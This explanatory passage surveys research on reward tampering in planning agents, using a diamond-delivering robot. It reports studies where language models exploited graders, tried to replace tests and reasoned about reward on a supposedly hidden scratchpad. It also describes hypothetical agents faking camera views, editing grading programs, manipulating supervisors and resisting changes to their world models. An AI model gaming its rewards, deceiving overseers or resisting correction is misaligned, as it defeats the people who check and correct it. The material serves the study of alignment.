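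The test cannot distinguish manipulation from teaching. If the rocks contain a valuable ore and the robot truthfully points this out, the supervisor's valuation may also rise from 3 to 10, and the robot gets 0 for a useful report. The subtraction also doesn't separate the effect of the action from other events in the meantime. If the supervisor learns from a newspaper that rocks have become valuable, the strictest version would assign 0 to every earlier action that led to a delivery of rocks. The test also allows actions that make people harder to please.

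The zeros apply to past actions, so they prevent future manipulation only if the agent's model generalises correctly to new cases. Hibbard himself finds it hard to imagine a proof that it will. He thinks designers may have to settle for estimating the probability that it does, since practical AI systems are likely to rely on statistical learning.

Hibbard's penalty is closest to neutralising, because the agent understands how its values arise but gains nothing from one way of raising them. The penalty does not require finding a concept inside the world model, but it does require assuming that the model can accurately simulate how people would judge, before and after any change.

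### Changing what language models read about AI

Researchers can test some of these ideas on language models, because engineers can choose the models' training text. In *pretraining*, a language model learns to predict a very large body of text, and *post-training* then turns it into an assistant. Some of the pretraining text is about AI systems, and researchers have tried both removing it and adding more.

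In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For one model, they used a blocklist to remove text about AI and text that portrayed intelligent non-human characters, such as HAL 9000, negatively. The list flagged 9.30 per cent of the main pretraining text. They repeated some of the remaining documents so that the model trained on as many tokens as an unfiltered one.

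The models then answered 4,174 questions, each of which describes a situation and offers two actions. One action is misaligned but tempting, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources. On questions drawn from articles about AI safety, the unfiltered model, prompted to answer as an AI assistant, chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time and the filtered model 31 per cent. On questions drawn from a textbook, the rates were 40 and 22 per cent.

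Removing the text made a clear difference but fell far short of excluding a concept. The filter left basic knowledge about AI in place, and each question explained the model's supposed situation. The questions also cover deception, flattery and the pursuit of power in general, so a lower rate is evidence that the model expects AI assistants to behave better, but little evidence of whether it wants reward.

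Adding text had a larger effect than filtering it. Tice and colleagues generated millions of synthetic documents about AIs in situations like those in the article questions, and added them to the unfiltered text at a rate of about 1 per cent. Documents about AIs that behaved badly raised the rate of misaligned choices from 45 to 51 per cent on those questions and made no difference on the textbook questions. Documents about AIs that behaved well lowered the rate to 9 per cent on the article questions and 6 per cent on the textbook questions. Adding the good examples to filtered text gave roughly the same result. Average scores on seven benchmarks of general ability fell by at most 4 percentage points. If these results hold for larger models, designers gain more by adding examples of good conduct than by filtering the text.

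The model with good examples still chose misaligned actions 9 per cent of the time after post-training, compared with 34 per cent for the unfiltered model. Both had identical post-training and a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. Oddly, the model with bad examples also did better than the unfiltered one. According to a forum summary of *Alignment Pretraining*, further training on harmless material partly undid the effect of post-training, and the models moved back towards their earlier rates.

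OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) gives reason to doubt that the effect carries over to stronger models. The researchers took a model about the size of o4-mini that had finished ordinary pretraining and trained it on 230,000 of the same synthetic documents, about 340 million tokens. One version's documents described well-behaved AIs, another's described badly behaved ones, and a third version was not trained on any of them. They then trained all three on mathematics, coding and other reasoning, with no safety training.

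On the original questions, the versions ranked in the expected order, with smaller gaps. On most tests of ordinary conversation, the version trained on good examples and the version trained on bad ones scored about the same, and on several tests both did better than the version trained on neither. Average scores did not differ significantly on tasks where the model acts as an agent, including impossible coding problems that it can pass only by cheating. OpenAI cautions that 340 million tokens may be too few and that documents introduced earlier in training might have a more lasting effect. The experiment added examples without removing anything from the pretraining text, so it doesn't show whether filtering would help.

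These documents are mostly about how AIs behave. Hu, Wright and colleagues came closer to varying a model's beliefs about its own grader in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. The Anthropic researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two sets of documents, each set in a different fictional world. In the first, Anthropic's training environments can be exploited and its model Claude always exploits them. In the second, the environments are completely secure and Claude never tries. The documents discuss exploiting a grader without showing an example. The researchers further trained pretrained models on either 149.9 million tokens of the first set or 92.3 million of the second, then gave them tasks that rewarded cutting corners.

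In the largest model, the rate of exploitation rose from 4.7 to 9.1 per cent after the first set and fell from 4.7 to 3.5 per cent after the second. In Haiku, a smaller model, it rose from 4.1 to 7.2 per cent after the first set and fell from 4.1 to 2.9 per cent after the second. But one of the other models showed no increase after the first set, and another showed no decrease after the second.

The models also wrote out their reasoning on a scratchpad that they had been told was hidden. Before this training, the largest model reasoned about how to get reward in 0.5 per cent of cases. The share rose to 7.3 per cent after the documents about a Claude that exploits its graders. It also rose to 2.2 per cent after the documents about a Claude that never does, even though the model cheated less. Hu and colleagues think this happened because some of the second set of documents describe following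 the user's intent as the best way to maximise reward. Designers who tell a model that its grader is secure also teach it that it has a grader.

The researchers also tested for tampering by giving Haiku programming problems along with the code that graded its answers, which had a flaw that let an answer replace the test. After simple training that rewarded only the format of the answers, the version with the first set of documents tried to replace the test in 0.09 per cent of cases, compared with 0.02 per cent for the version without documents. It succeeded in 0.03 per cent of cases, and no other version succeeded at all. More realistic post-training brought the rate to zero or close to it.

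The post-training may have hidden a tendency without removing it. In a further experiment, the models showed very little reward-seeking reasoning after being trained to be helpful. The researchers then put them in an environment that rewarded exploitation. All of them exploited it more, but those that had been trained on text about a Claude that exploits its graders reasoned about reward far more often than the rest.

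The two sets of documents differ both in what they teach about the grader and in how they describe Claude's character ("aims to maximize its reward function above all else"), so the experiment can't show which difference caused the change. To separate the two effects, researchers would need documents that describe the grader accurately and leave out the model's own goals.

*Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) describes models that learned to cheat on coding tests and then began to misbehave in unrelated ways. The researchers had first trained a model on documents about ways to cheat, which alone did not make it misbehave more. In one experiment, they added a single line to the instructions during reinforcement learning to make clear that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time, but its wider misbehaviour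 at the end of training fell by 75 to 90 per cent. They hypothesise that models learn from ordinary text to associate cheating with bad conduct in general, and that the added line breaks this association. The model's understanding of what its cheating meant seems to have mattered more here than whether it knew how to cheat.

Hiding the grader only during tests could do more harm than good. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model that misbehaved to satisfy graders but appeared aligned in tests without a clear grader. A test that conceals the grader can therefore miss this motive.

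## What the reward function should read: observations, beliefs or predicted states

A hand-coded reward function takes real sensor data. The diamond robot's grading program takes a picture from the overhead camera and returns the number of diamonds in it. When the robot plans, it has no picture of the future to give the program. In many designs, an imagined future consists of latent variables, the world model's internal quantities, which the program can't take as input. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes planners that start from the current latent state and simulate the states that would follow each sequence of actions.

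Programmers call this a type mismatch because the function accepts one kind of input and the planner supplies another. Designers can either turn the imagined state back into a picture or write a reward function that reads something else. This choice determines whether the robot has an incentive to hold a picture of ten diamonds in front of the lens.

### Scoring the predicted picture

Engineers can train a decoder, a network that converts latent states into pictures, and run the diamond counter on those pictures. This lets them keep the original program without knowing what any latent variable means. The current-reward-function robot works this way, and it chooses Camera because the predicted picture contains ten diamonds.

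Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied this kind of tampering in a very general form. They imagine a *delusion box*, which is any mechanism that lets an agent alter its observations before it receives them. At each step the world produces an observation *o*ᵉ, the box runs a program *d* on it, and the agent receives

*o* = *d*(*o*ᵉ).

The agent writes the program *d* as part of its action. The box initially passes everything through unchanged. Nothing in the outside world can read *d*, so no supervisor could catch the agent using it. Ring and Orseau consider four idealised agents that differ mainly in what they maximise.

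| Agent | What it maximises | Does it keep using the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward contained in its observations | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | The chance of soon observing that its goal is achieved | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | The number of observations it predicts correctly | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about its environment | No |

The reinforcement-learning agent programs the box to show the maximum reward, 1, at every step. It doesn't have to be certain that the box exists. If *P* is the probability that it does, relying on the box is worth at least *P* per step. If the agent earns an average of *r̄* without the box, ignoring the box is worth at most *Pr̄* + (1 − *P*), even on the generous assumption that a world without a box would pay the maximum. The agent therefore starts using the box no later than when

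*P* > 1/(2 − *r̄*).

A robot that earns 3 out of a possible 10 has *r̄* = 0.3, so it would use the box once it was about 59 per cent sure of it.

The goal-seeking agent is closer to the current-reward-function robot, because it has no reward signal and judges futures by a fixed function of its observations. It values a goal half as much for each additional step it takes to reach. If honest work would produce the right observations in four steps and the box could display them in one, the agent would use the box once it assigned a probability above 1/8 to the box existing. Protecting the scoring function doesn't prevent this. Ring and Orseau note that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which inspired the current-reward-function design, would not keep an agent from using the box either.

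The prediction-seeking agent makes its inputs as monotonous as possible, since a constant signal is easy to predict. The knowledge-seeking agent instead seeks observations that rule out as many hypotheses about the world as possible, and it can rule out very few with a box that shows only what the agent told it to show. Ring and Orseau argue for these results but don't claim to prove them rigorously. Their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent covers a version that already knows its environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. Curiosity alone wouldn't make a robot deliver diamonds, though, and it might lead the robot to take the camera apart.

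The reinforcement-learning agent can use the box to forge its reward and leave its other observations alone, so it still sees the world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace the observations themselves, so they can no longer see the world. If something in the world could damage its code, a goal-seeking agent might therefore seek safety by hiding, removing threats or negotiating before it used the box.

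### Adding the agent's actions

The goal-seeking agent's function reads only observations, but the agent's history also contains evidence of the deception, because it records the agent's actions, including every program it has sent to the box. A reward function that read the diamond robot's actions as well as its pictures could give no reward for ten diamonds that appeared just after the robot lifted a sheet of paper to the lens.

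Everitt and Hutter show that such a function exists whenever some fixed, non-random way of acting reliably completes the task. The function rewards the agent only as long as the agent's history matches that way of acting. In one version of their grid puzzle, it would reward an agent for moving one step up, one step right and then stopping. Any detour to the tiles that add fake diamonds would end the rewards.

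They describe this solution as "perhaps impractical". An engineer who knew the right sequence of actions could program the agent to carry it out. A useful reward function has to recognise a completed task however the agent did it, so it must also recognise every way of misleading the camera. The robot could hang the picture from a string on Monday and let the string sag into view on Thursday. To catch this, the function would have to infer how Monday's actions affected Thursday's camera image, which is the kind of inference the world model already makes.

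### Scoring what the agent believes

A planning agent usually summarises its history in a *belief state*, which contains what the agent needs from the past to predict future observations. The belief state may be a list of probabilities for different situations, or the internal state of a neural network. In 2012, Hibbard proposed *model-based utility functions*, which read the agent's model of the environment instead of its observations. Observations still matter because they keep the model accurate, but the agent gets no reward for the observations themselves.

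Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, explains the idea with an example from his own life. He does not become a methamphetamine addict because his model of the world predicts that addiction would make him stop valuing his health and his wife. He values both now, so he counts their loss as a bad consequence. If he cared only about pleasant sensations, the drug might look attractive.

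The example combines two protections. Hibbard judges the future by his present motives, as the current-reward-function agent does, and his motives concern things in his model of the world, such as his health. The first protection alone stops the diamond robot from choosing Program. The robot also needs the second to reject Camera, because it must care about diamonds rather than pictures of them.

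Suppose the robot's reward function now reads the robot's beliefs. After raising the picture, the robot remembers doing so and believes the goal area is empty, so Camera scores 0.

Everitt and Hutter point out that Hibbard showed this only for specific cases, and they set out the general requirements. One is that the belief state represents progress on the task. If the world model is trained to predict observations, training encourages it to track the diamonds only if their positions might affect something the robot could later observe. In the grid puzzle, the agent can remove the fake diamonds and see the real ones again, so an accurate model keeps track of both. If the robot could never again see the goal area or anything affected by it, training would not encourage the model to keep track of what was there.

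The reward function can encourage the robot to check by paying only when the evidence is clear. Suppose the robot has sent 3 diamonds down a chute and is 80 per cent sure that they all arrived, with a 20 per cent chance that none did. Going to look would settle the matter. If the reward is the expected number of diamonds, the robot scores 2.4 whether it looks or not:

0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.4.

If the reward is 3 whenever the robot is at least 95 per cent sure, the robot scores 0 by staying away and 2.4 on average by looking, so it looks. But if the threshold is 75 per cent, the robot already scores 3, and looking would lower its average to 2.4, so it has a reason to avoid evidence. Designers who reward confidence therefore have to set the threshold above the confidence a careless robot would have.

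### When the agent changes its own beliefs

An agent scored on its beliefs might corrupt them. The robot could edit its world model tonight so that tomorrow it believes there are ten diamonds in the goal area. This would be the same as the Program plan, except that the robot would edit its world model instead of the grading program.

The edit's score depends on which world model the planner uses to compute the beliefs it scores. If the planner scores the beliefs the robot will actually have tomorrow, the edit scores 10. If it uses today's world model to work out what the robot should believe after the edit, the result is that the goal area is empty and the robot's new model is wrong, so the edit scores 0. Everitt and Hutter use today's model, for the same reason that they use today's reward function.

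World models also change legitimately as they learn, and the same belief may then take a different numerical form. In an example adapted from Everitt and Hutter, the current model could represent 90 per cent confidence that the goal area is full as (0.9, 0.1), while the retrained model represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that gives more reward when the first number is high would reward a full goal area before retraining and an empty one afterwards.

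An agent that takes changes to its world model into account when planning may try to prevent them, as it may with changes to its reward function, even if the training would correct the model's mistakes. It could accept the training if its reward function changed to match the new model. An agent that plans as if its current model will not change has no such motive, provided that its reward function is fixed and its world model affects the world only through the agent's actions. Each time its designers updated the model, they would have to translate the reward function themselves.

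Even with a stable world model, the reward function may score a belief as if it meant something else. Everitt and Hutter warn that the agent could then game the function by bringing itself into such belief states. For instance, the function might score the pattern of numbers for "three diamonds and a large mirror" as six diamonds. The robot would then fetch a mirror to raise its score, while still correctly believing that it had only three diamonds.

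Everitt and Hutter think designers can in principle learn to read an agent's beliefs if it has no motive to alter its world model, because the relationship between situations and beliefs then stays stable. They leave it to experiments to show whether reward functions based on beliefs are easier to design than those based on histories, and whether training can encourage agents to have beliefs that people can read.

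### Scoring the predicted goal area

If the world model has a variable *D* for the number of diamonds in the goal area, the reward function can read the predicted value of *D* directly. This is a simple case of scoring beliefs, in which the function uses only the robot's belief about *D*. The robot predicts *D* with its current world model.

| What the planner scores | Work | Program | Camera | Supervisor |
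|---|---|---|---|---|
| The grade it expects to receive | 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| The predicted picture | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Predicted pictures and actions | 3 | 0 | 0 if the function recognises the trick, otherwise 10 | 0 |
| Predicted diamonds in the goal area | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, only the Work plan scores above 0, so the robot would gain nothing from any of the three kinds of tampering.

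These scores depend on the world model containing an accurate *D*. If the engineers mistakenly attach the reward function to "diamond shapes in the camera's view", Camera scores 10 again. The two variables have the same value whenever the camera's view isn't faked, so telling them apart takes separate work.

Hibbard replies to the worry about accuracy that an agent with a bad world model will fail in much simpler ways than wireheading. If he mistook a pistol on the table for a hair dryer, for example, he might shoot himself while drying his hair. He is right that any planner needs a good model. But an error like this hurts the agent by its own standards, so experience and caution tend to correct it. An error that makes a worthless plan look excellent is different because the planner will prefer that plan to all the others.

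### Where existing agents get their scores

Many model-based agents learn a function for reading latent states instead of using a hand-written one. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, plans with a learned model that predicts immediate reward and longer-term value. Byrnes describes an agent with the same two predictors in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*.

The Dreamer agents of Danijar Hafner and colleagues also train on imagined experience. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) describes two of their systems from 2025. One uses a single learned world model and reward predictor across many control tasks, and the other trains agents inside larger learned world models.

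A learned reward predictor solves the type mismatch because it takes latent states as input. But it is trained to predict the reward the agent received, which for the diamond robot is the grade. If it learns to predict the grade accurately even when the robot tampers, the planner's scores return to those in the first row of the table, where Program scores 10. Program's score might stay low only while the robot has no experience of tampering.

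A more recent design also depends on received reward. *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* (2026) describes agents that plan with a world model built around a model of images and language. Such an agent can learn to predict a state without learning how much reward the state will bring, so before it improves its behaviour in imagination, its designers train a *critic*, which estimates future reward, on returns from real experience. They freeze the world model and the part that chooses actions during this training.

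Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a different arrangement in his 2022 position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. His agent has a cost module that computes a single number, the agent's "discomfort", which the agent tries to keep low over the long run. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, the module combines an *intrinsic cost*, which designers hard-wire and training cannot change, with a critic, which learns to predict future values of the intrinsic cost. In colloquium slides, LeCun (2022) applies the cost to each state in a predicted sequence, and the agent searches for the actions with the lowest total cost.

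This design resembles the last row of the table, except that the agent seeks a low cost instead of a high reward. The agent has no external grade to predict, because even the critic learns from the fixed function. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), a set of lecture notes on the proposal, compares the intrinsic cost to basic needs such as hunger and pain, and changes in the critic to the influence of culture and other people.

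The fixed function is hard to write. LeCun's examples for a robot include excessive force, dangerous heat and a low battery, which sensors can measure. But a cost based on a predicted battery gauge still depends on a predicted observation, so the robot could lower the cost by tampering with the gauge. His social examples, such as taking pleasure in the joy of nearby people, concern states that no sensor measures. If the world model keeps learning while the cost function stays fixed, the same latent variable may also come to mean something else, as in the example with (0.9, 0.1).

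In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes tries to fill in the missing details of LeCun's proposal. He supposes that people rate video frames from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether a human is praising the robot. Engineers train a network on the ratings, freeze it and install it in the cost module. The robot might then notice that it likes films of happy people, start making its own, and discover that certain odd textures give a film an extremely good score. Even with the network frozen, the robot can search for inputs on which the network is wrong. Because the network in this version reads video frames, the robot's filmmaking is a more elaborate form of Camera.

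In another of Byrnes's examples, the robot straps people into beds and keeps them on heroin drips, and in their delirium they praise it. Changing the reward function's input would not fix this, because the fault is in the rule that rewards praise. An accurate world model would include the people's praise, so a reward function that read the predicted state would still reward the robot.

LeCun's later paper with Lucas Maes and others, *LeWorldModel* (2026, cited in *IMWM*, 2026), concerns the part of the proposal that predicts states. Its model is a joint-embedding predictive architecture, which predicts a learned summary of what comes next rather than every pixel. Better predictions of this kind would give a fixed cost function more reliable input, but designers would still have to decide what the function should measure.

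### Whether the planner can use the real reward function

Abram Demski and Byrnes disagreed about learned reward predictors in a discussion of Byrnes's *My AGI Threat Model*. The agent in that post judges predicted futures with a learned value function. Byrnes had said this function would differ from the reward function, partly because the two take different inputs.

Demski replied that nobody should want the reward and value functions to be equal. If an agent gets reward for being high up, sitting at the top of a slide brings a high reward now but has a low value, because the agent will soon be at the bottom. A value function is correct if it gives the right total of future rewards for a given reward function and world model. If a planner simulates whole futures and can call the reward function, it can add up the rewards itself and has little need for a separate value function.

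Byrnes answered that his agent can't call the reward function on an imagined future. It has to predict the function's output, which may depend on something as hard to foresee as whether a person will be pleased. Demski said this was his objection. He wanted the agent to have direct access to the program that calculates reward, as an observation-utility agent does, because "learning the reward function is asking for trouble". He added that hard-coding it is asking for trouble too.

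Byrnes then suggested viewing the value function in his design as a somewhat messy utility function, and the reward function as an external process that occasionally changes it. The agent would already judge futures by its current value function, so it would have no automatic motive to wirehead, though it could acquire one. Demski found this reasonable but thought the result would be "a big mess", because it is hard to see what evidence would show the agent that its designers don't want it to wirehead. He was also reluctant to make reward the only kind of feedback.

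The two positions suit different reward functions. The diamond counter is a short program, so the robot can have the access Demski wants once its designers fix the type mismatch, either by adding a decoder or by rewriting the counter to read *D*. A person's approval can't be copied into a planner, so an agent that works for approval needs a learned substitute. Byrnes is right that the substitute need not make the agent want reward. But he offers no assurance that it will make the agent want the right thing, and he says his post states the problem without solving it.

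### How planning exploits errors

A learned reward model has errors, and a planner is likely to find them because it picks the plan with the highest predicted score. Suppose the robot's reward model correctly scores Work at 3 and 99.9 per cent of useless plans at 0, but scores the remaining 0.1 per cent at 5. If the errors are independent and the planner compares Work with 100 useless plans, it has about a 10 per cent chance of choosing an overrated one. If it compares Work with 10,000, the chance is above 99.99 per cent, even though the reward model is equally accurate in both cases.

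Simulating each plan many times doesn't solve this. Averaging reduces errors that vary randomly between simulations, but *On Training in Imagination* proves that it doesn't remove the effect of a *bias*, an error in a consistent direction, when the bias varies with the agent's behaviour. Adding half a point to every plan would leave the ranking unchanged, but if the model adds it only to plans that involve shiny objects, training pushes the robot towards those objects.

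A perfect reward function would not fix errors in the world model. Suppose the robot's model predicts that ten diamonds dropped down a ventilation shaft will land in the goal area, when in fact they will get stuck in the pipe. The reward function correctly gives ten delivered diamonds a 10, so the robot drops them down the shaft and delivers none, even though it hasn't tampered with anything.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines this problem. A world model is *exploitable* if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment. The central theorem is that exploitation is essentially unavoidable when the agent can choose from a large set of policies. For a finite set, some conditions guarantee that a reward function can't be hacked in this sense, but no corresponding conditions rule out exploitation of a world model.

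The definition requires only one pair of policies in the wrong order, so the theorem doesn't show that a planner will find the pair or that the mistake will be serious. The same work defines a weaker notion of exploitation and derives a *safe horizon*, the number of steps ahead an agent can plan and still avoid it. A short horizon can rule out useful plans, since a robot that looks only a day ahead would never build a ramp that takes two days. Cohen's pessimistic agent, which judges each plan by the plausible model that predicts the lowest reward, would also choose fewer overrated plans, but it would pass over some good ones.

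Some of these errors are easier to correct than others. When the robot finds that its diamonds never came out of the shaft, it can update its world model, and a reward function that reads *D* will score the shaft at 0 next time. If the reward function reads the wrong variable, the robot's observations won't correct the error, because the world model is already right. A reward predictor that keeps training on grades is corrected only to match the grades more closely. After the robot holds up its picture and receives a 10, the predictor becomes better at predicting grades, which gives the robot more reason to choose Camera.

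## Finding the intended variable in a learned world model

A reward function that reads *D*, the predicted number of diamonds in the goal area, gives the robot no reward for holding up a picture. But engineers have to find *D* before they can use it, and the variables in a learned world model aren't labelled. The robot's model might hold ten thousand numbers. One of them might be the diamond count, or the count might depend on several hundred numbers that also encode the lighting and the robot's position.

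One remedy is to have the supervisor record how many diamonds are in the goal area in each of a few thousand situations. Engineers then train a *classifier*, here a small network that predicts the supervisor's number from the world model's latent state, and give it to the planner as a reward function. But if several variables match the supervisor's numbers on these examples, the classifier may learn to track any of them.

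### Three ways to teach a goal

In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Abram Demski compares three ways of teaching a machine to build bridges. The simplest is ordinary supervised learning, in which a network learns from camera footage to tell successful bridge-building from everything else. A machine that uses this network's output to choose its plans can score well by playing a video of bridge-building in front of its camera. Its designers can add negative examples, such as footage of someone putting a television in front of the lens, but they can't foresee every trick, especially if the rest of the machine keeps learning after they have frozen the network.

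In *model-utility learning*, the machine first learns a world model by training only to predict well. A separate classifier then learns the goal from labelled examples, using the world model's state as input instead of the footage. The robot's engineers trained their diamond classifier the same way. Demski thinks one might reasonably expect such a machine to reject even a trick it had never encountered, and for the right reason, that the plan doesn't involve physically building a bridge.

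In *human hypothesis evaluation*, people also judge what the classifier has learned. Demski proposes it because model-utility learning has a flaw that more examples can't fix.

### Why the labels can favour the wrong variable

The flaw follows from four premises:

1. People, or something else in the world, produced the labels.
2. The world model represents the labelling as well as the bridges.
3. A classifier that reads "what people labelled as a bridge" matches every label, while one that reads "a bridge" matches only the labels people got right.
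4. Training chooses between classifiers by how well they match the labels.

If all four conditions hold, training may select the labelling, and it can never select the bridges for being more accurate. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne similarly argue that an agent can't separate a reward message from what it refers to.

For the robot, let *y*ᵢ be the label on example *i*, *L*ᵢ the number the supervisor recorded, and *D*ᵢ the actual number of diamonds. The label is the supervisor's record, so *y*ᵢ = *L*ᵢ on every example. A classifier that reads *L* therefore makes no errors, while one that reads *D* makes an error whenever the supervisor recorded the wrong number.

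Three training days show what negative examples can do.

| Training day | Diamond shapes in the picture | Diamonds in the goal area (*D*) | Supervisor's record (*L*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A staged fake that the supervisor knows about | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| A fake that nobody notices | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The staged fake rules out a classifier that counts diamond shapes in the picture, but it doesn't separate *D* from *L*, since both are 0. The unnoticed fake separates them but favours *L*. An example could favour *D* over *L* only if its label differed from the label the engineers gave it, which is impossible. If they later correct the record, the correction becomes the label, and "what the file finally contained" still fits perfectly.

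The premise about the world model is the easiest to challenge. The robot's model doesn't need to represent the supervisor's log if the log affects nothing the robot observes, just as it doesn't need to represent a withheld reward signal. But the log seems unlikely to stay without effect in a building where the supervisor acts on his counts. The argument also doesn't establish which variable training will select when the two fit equally well.

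### What the four plans score now

Suppose the classifier has learned to read *L*, and the supervisor continues to record a count every evening.

| Variable the reward function reads | Work | Program | Camera | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamonds in the goal area | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Diamond shapes in the picture | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| What the supervisor records as a diamond | 3 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

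Program scores 0 because the supervisor sees an empty goal area and records no diamonds. Camera scores 10 because the supervisor watches through the same lens as the grading program. Supervisor scores 10 because the supervisor has agreed to count rocks and records ten of them.

Tampering again raises a plan's score, even though the robot's world model may contain no reward signal. Finding the robot's concept of its grade and disconnecting it from the value function wouldn't help, because the planner doesn't use that concept. Reading the model's state is worse than scoring the predicted picture, because two kinds of tampering now raise the score instead of one. The robot could also write a 10 in the log itself.

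Demski worries that the system might learn that building a bridge means the particular situations people recorded and labelled for it, which is narrower than "whatever people would call a bridge". If the robot learned the narrower meaning and the supervisor stopped keeping records, Work would score 0 however many diamonds it delivered, so the robot would have a reason to keep the supervisor at his desk making records.

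### Trying to break the tie

The classifier reads a finished world model that already represents both diamonds and what the supervisor records as a diamond, so simplicity does not necessarily favour *D*, even though the description of the record involves a supervisor as well as diamonds. If each is one variable among a million, picking out either takes about 20 bits. If the model represents diamonds through thousands of positions and materials, but the record as a single number, the record is simpler to pick out.

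Suppose *D* starts with an advantage of 100 bits, and the labels answer a yes-or-no question about whether a diamond is present. If the supervisor mistakes quartz for diamond in one answer out of a hundred, a classifier that reads *D* and treats his mistakes as random loses about 0.08 bits per example. A classifier that reads *L* loses nothing, provided the world model can predict the mistakes. *D*'s advantage is therefore gone after about 1,240 examples. Unpredictable recording errors would do less harm, because they would count against both classifiers equally unless the robot could see the log.

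Demski suggests asking people to classify examples from imaginary worlds where nobody is checking for bridges. The engineers could describe an empty building with three diamonds in its goal area and no supervisor. People would answer 3, but nobody in that world has recorded anything, so *L* is 0. This helps because it rules out the hypothesis about recorded situations. It doesn't rule out "what people would answer if someone described this to them", which fits the imaginary examples as well as the real ones.

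In human hypothesis evaluation, people also tell the system which hypotheses are good, and the system tries to predict their judgments when it chooses between models. Demski isn't sure exactly how this should work. If the engineers could see that one candidate counts diamonds and another counts entries in a log, they could reject the second. To see this, they would need an explanation of the robot's learned model that people can understand, which Demski calls a "pandora's box" of its own.

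One reader of his post worried that a machine might learn the category "things that cause the human to include them" among the examples, and then produce things that would have overwhelmed the person's judgement. Another pointed out that a particular pattern of sensory data is also a physical event, so a classifier that reads the world model could still learn to value a particular picture. Demski shared the intuition that there should be some way to tell the system what mistake it is making, but thought that fixing such failures seemed to require changing how people give feedback.

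### When the model has no such variable

The labelling argument assumes that the intended variable exists somewhere in the model. In *The Pointers Problem*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth explains why it may not. People care more about things they infer, such as whether someone is happy, than about the light that reaches their eyes. In his simplified picture, a person tries to maximise the expected value of a utility function whose inputs are latent variables in the person's own world model.

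The person may never learn the true values of those variables. Wentworth gives the example of someone who wants a friend who disappeared ten years ago to be living happily, but who may never find out. He also considers someone who wants ghosts to be happy, and not just to believe that they are. If ghosts don't exist, an AI that wants to help this person has nothing to make happy.

Wentworth defines the *pointers problem* as finding which things, if any, in the world or in another world model correspond to the latent variables in a person's model. An AI that adopts the person's model may predict badly, but the variables the person cares about may be undefined in a better model.

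The robot's supervisor might ask for lucky diamonds. An accurate world model has no variable for luck, but it may well have one for "stones the supervisor calls lucky". If he labels a thousand stones, the classifier can fit his labels only with this variable. When the intended property doesn't exist, labelled examples therefore lead to the variable that rewards the robot for persuading its supervisor.

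Some concepts do seem to carry over between minds. Wentworth's example is "tree", since even an alien could notice that examining one tree reveals something about others. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give a condition under which such a translation must exist. They consider two agents that assign the same probabilities to a pair of observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Each agent's latent variable Λ must account for everything the observations have in common:

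*P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) × *P*(*X*₂ | Λ).

An agent can then be sure that its variable is a function of the other agent's variable if and only if its own variable can be worked out from *X*₁ alone and also from *X*₂ alone. Wentworth and Lorell call such a variable a *natural latent*. Their example is the temperature of a gas. Any large chunk of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one chunk give no information about the details of a distant one.

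The condition is sufficient because everything the two observations share must pass through the other agent's variable. It is also necessary, because a guarantee that covers every possible agent has to cover one that uses *X*₁ itself as its latent variable and one that uses *X*₂.

The robot's building could have both a camera and a scale under the goal area. If each instrument alone reveals the diamond count, and nothing else connects their readings, any model that explains both readings must determine the count. The first condition fails during Camera, when the picture shows ten diamonds and the scale shows no weight. The theorem allows for approximation, so a few such days in a long record would barely affect the guarantee. But the guarantee is an average over the agents' shared predictions, so it gives little assurance about the unusual days a tampering robot would choose.

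The theorem also doesn't distinguish diamonds from records. Two natural latents for the same observations determine each other, so *D* and *L* are equally natural on days when the supervisor counts correctly. Wentworth and Lorell stress that a natural latent doesn't always exist, and their proof doesn't show how to find the translation inside a neural network.

### When the model is rebuilt

Even a correct connection can break when the world model improves. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. Its designers replace its classical physics with quantum physics, and the new model may not refer to atoms. The agent then faces an *ontological crisis*, because its goal may be undefined in the model it now plans with.

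An agent could avoid the crisis by defining its goal in terms of observations, which keep the same form when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this for much the same reason that predicted pictures are a poor target.

He instead translates the new model back into the old one. *U* assigns a value to each old state, and *φ* maps each new state to probabilities over old states. The new state's score is the expected value of *U* under those probabilities. To choose *φ*, his method also looks for a translation from the old model to the new one. It picks the pair of translations that lets each model best reproduce the other's predictions about what the agent will see and what its actions will do.

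De Blanc tested this method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. In the best of ten runs, the method matched the old ends with the new ends and treated the new middle position as a roughly even mixture of the two old inner ones. The new right-hand end got a value of 1 and every other position got 0, as most people would expect.

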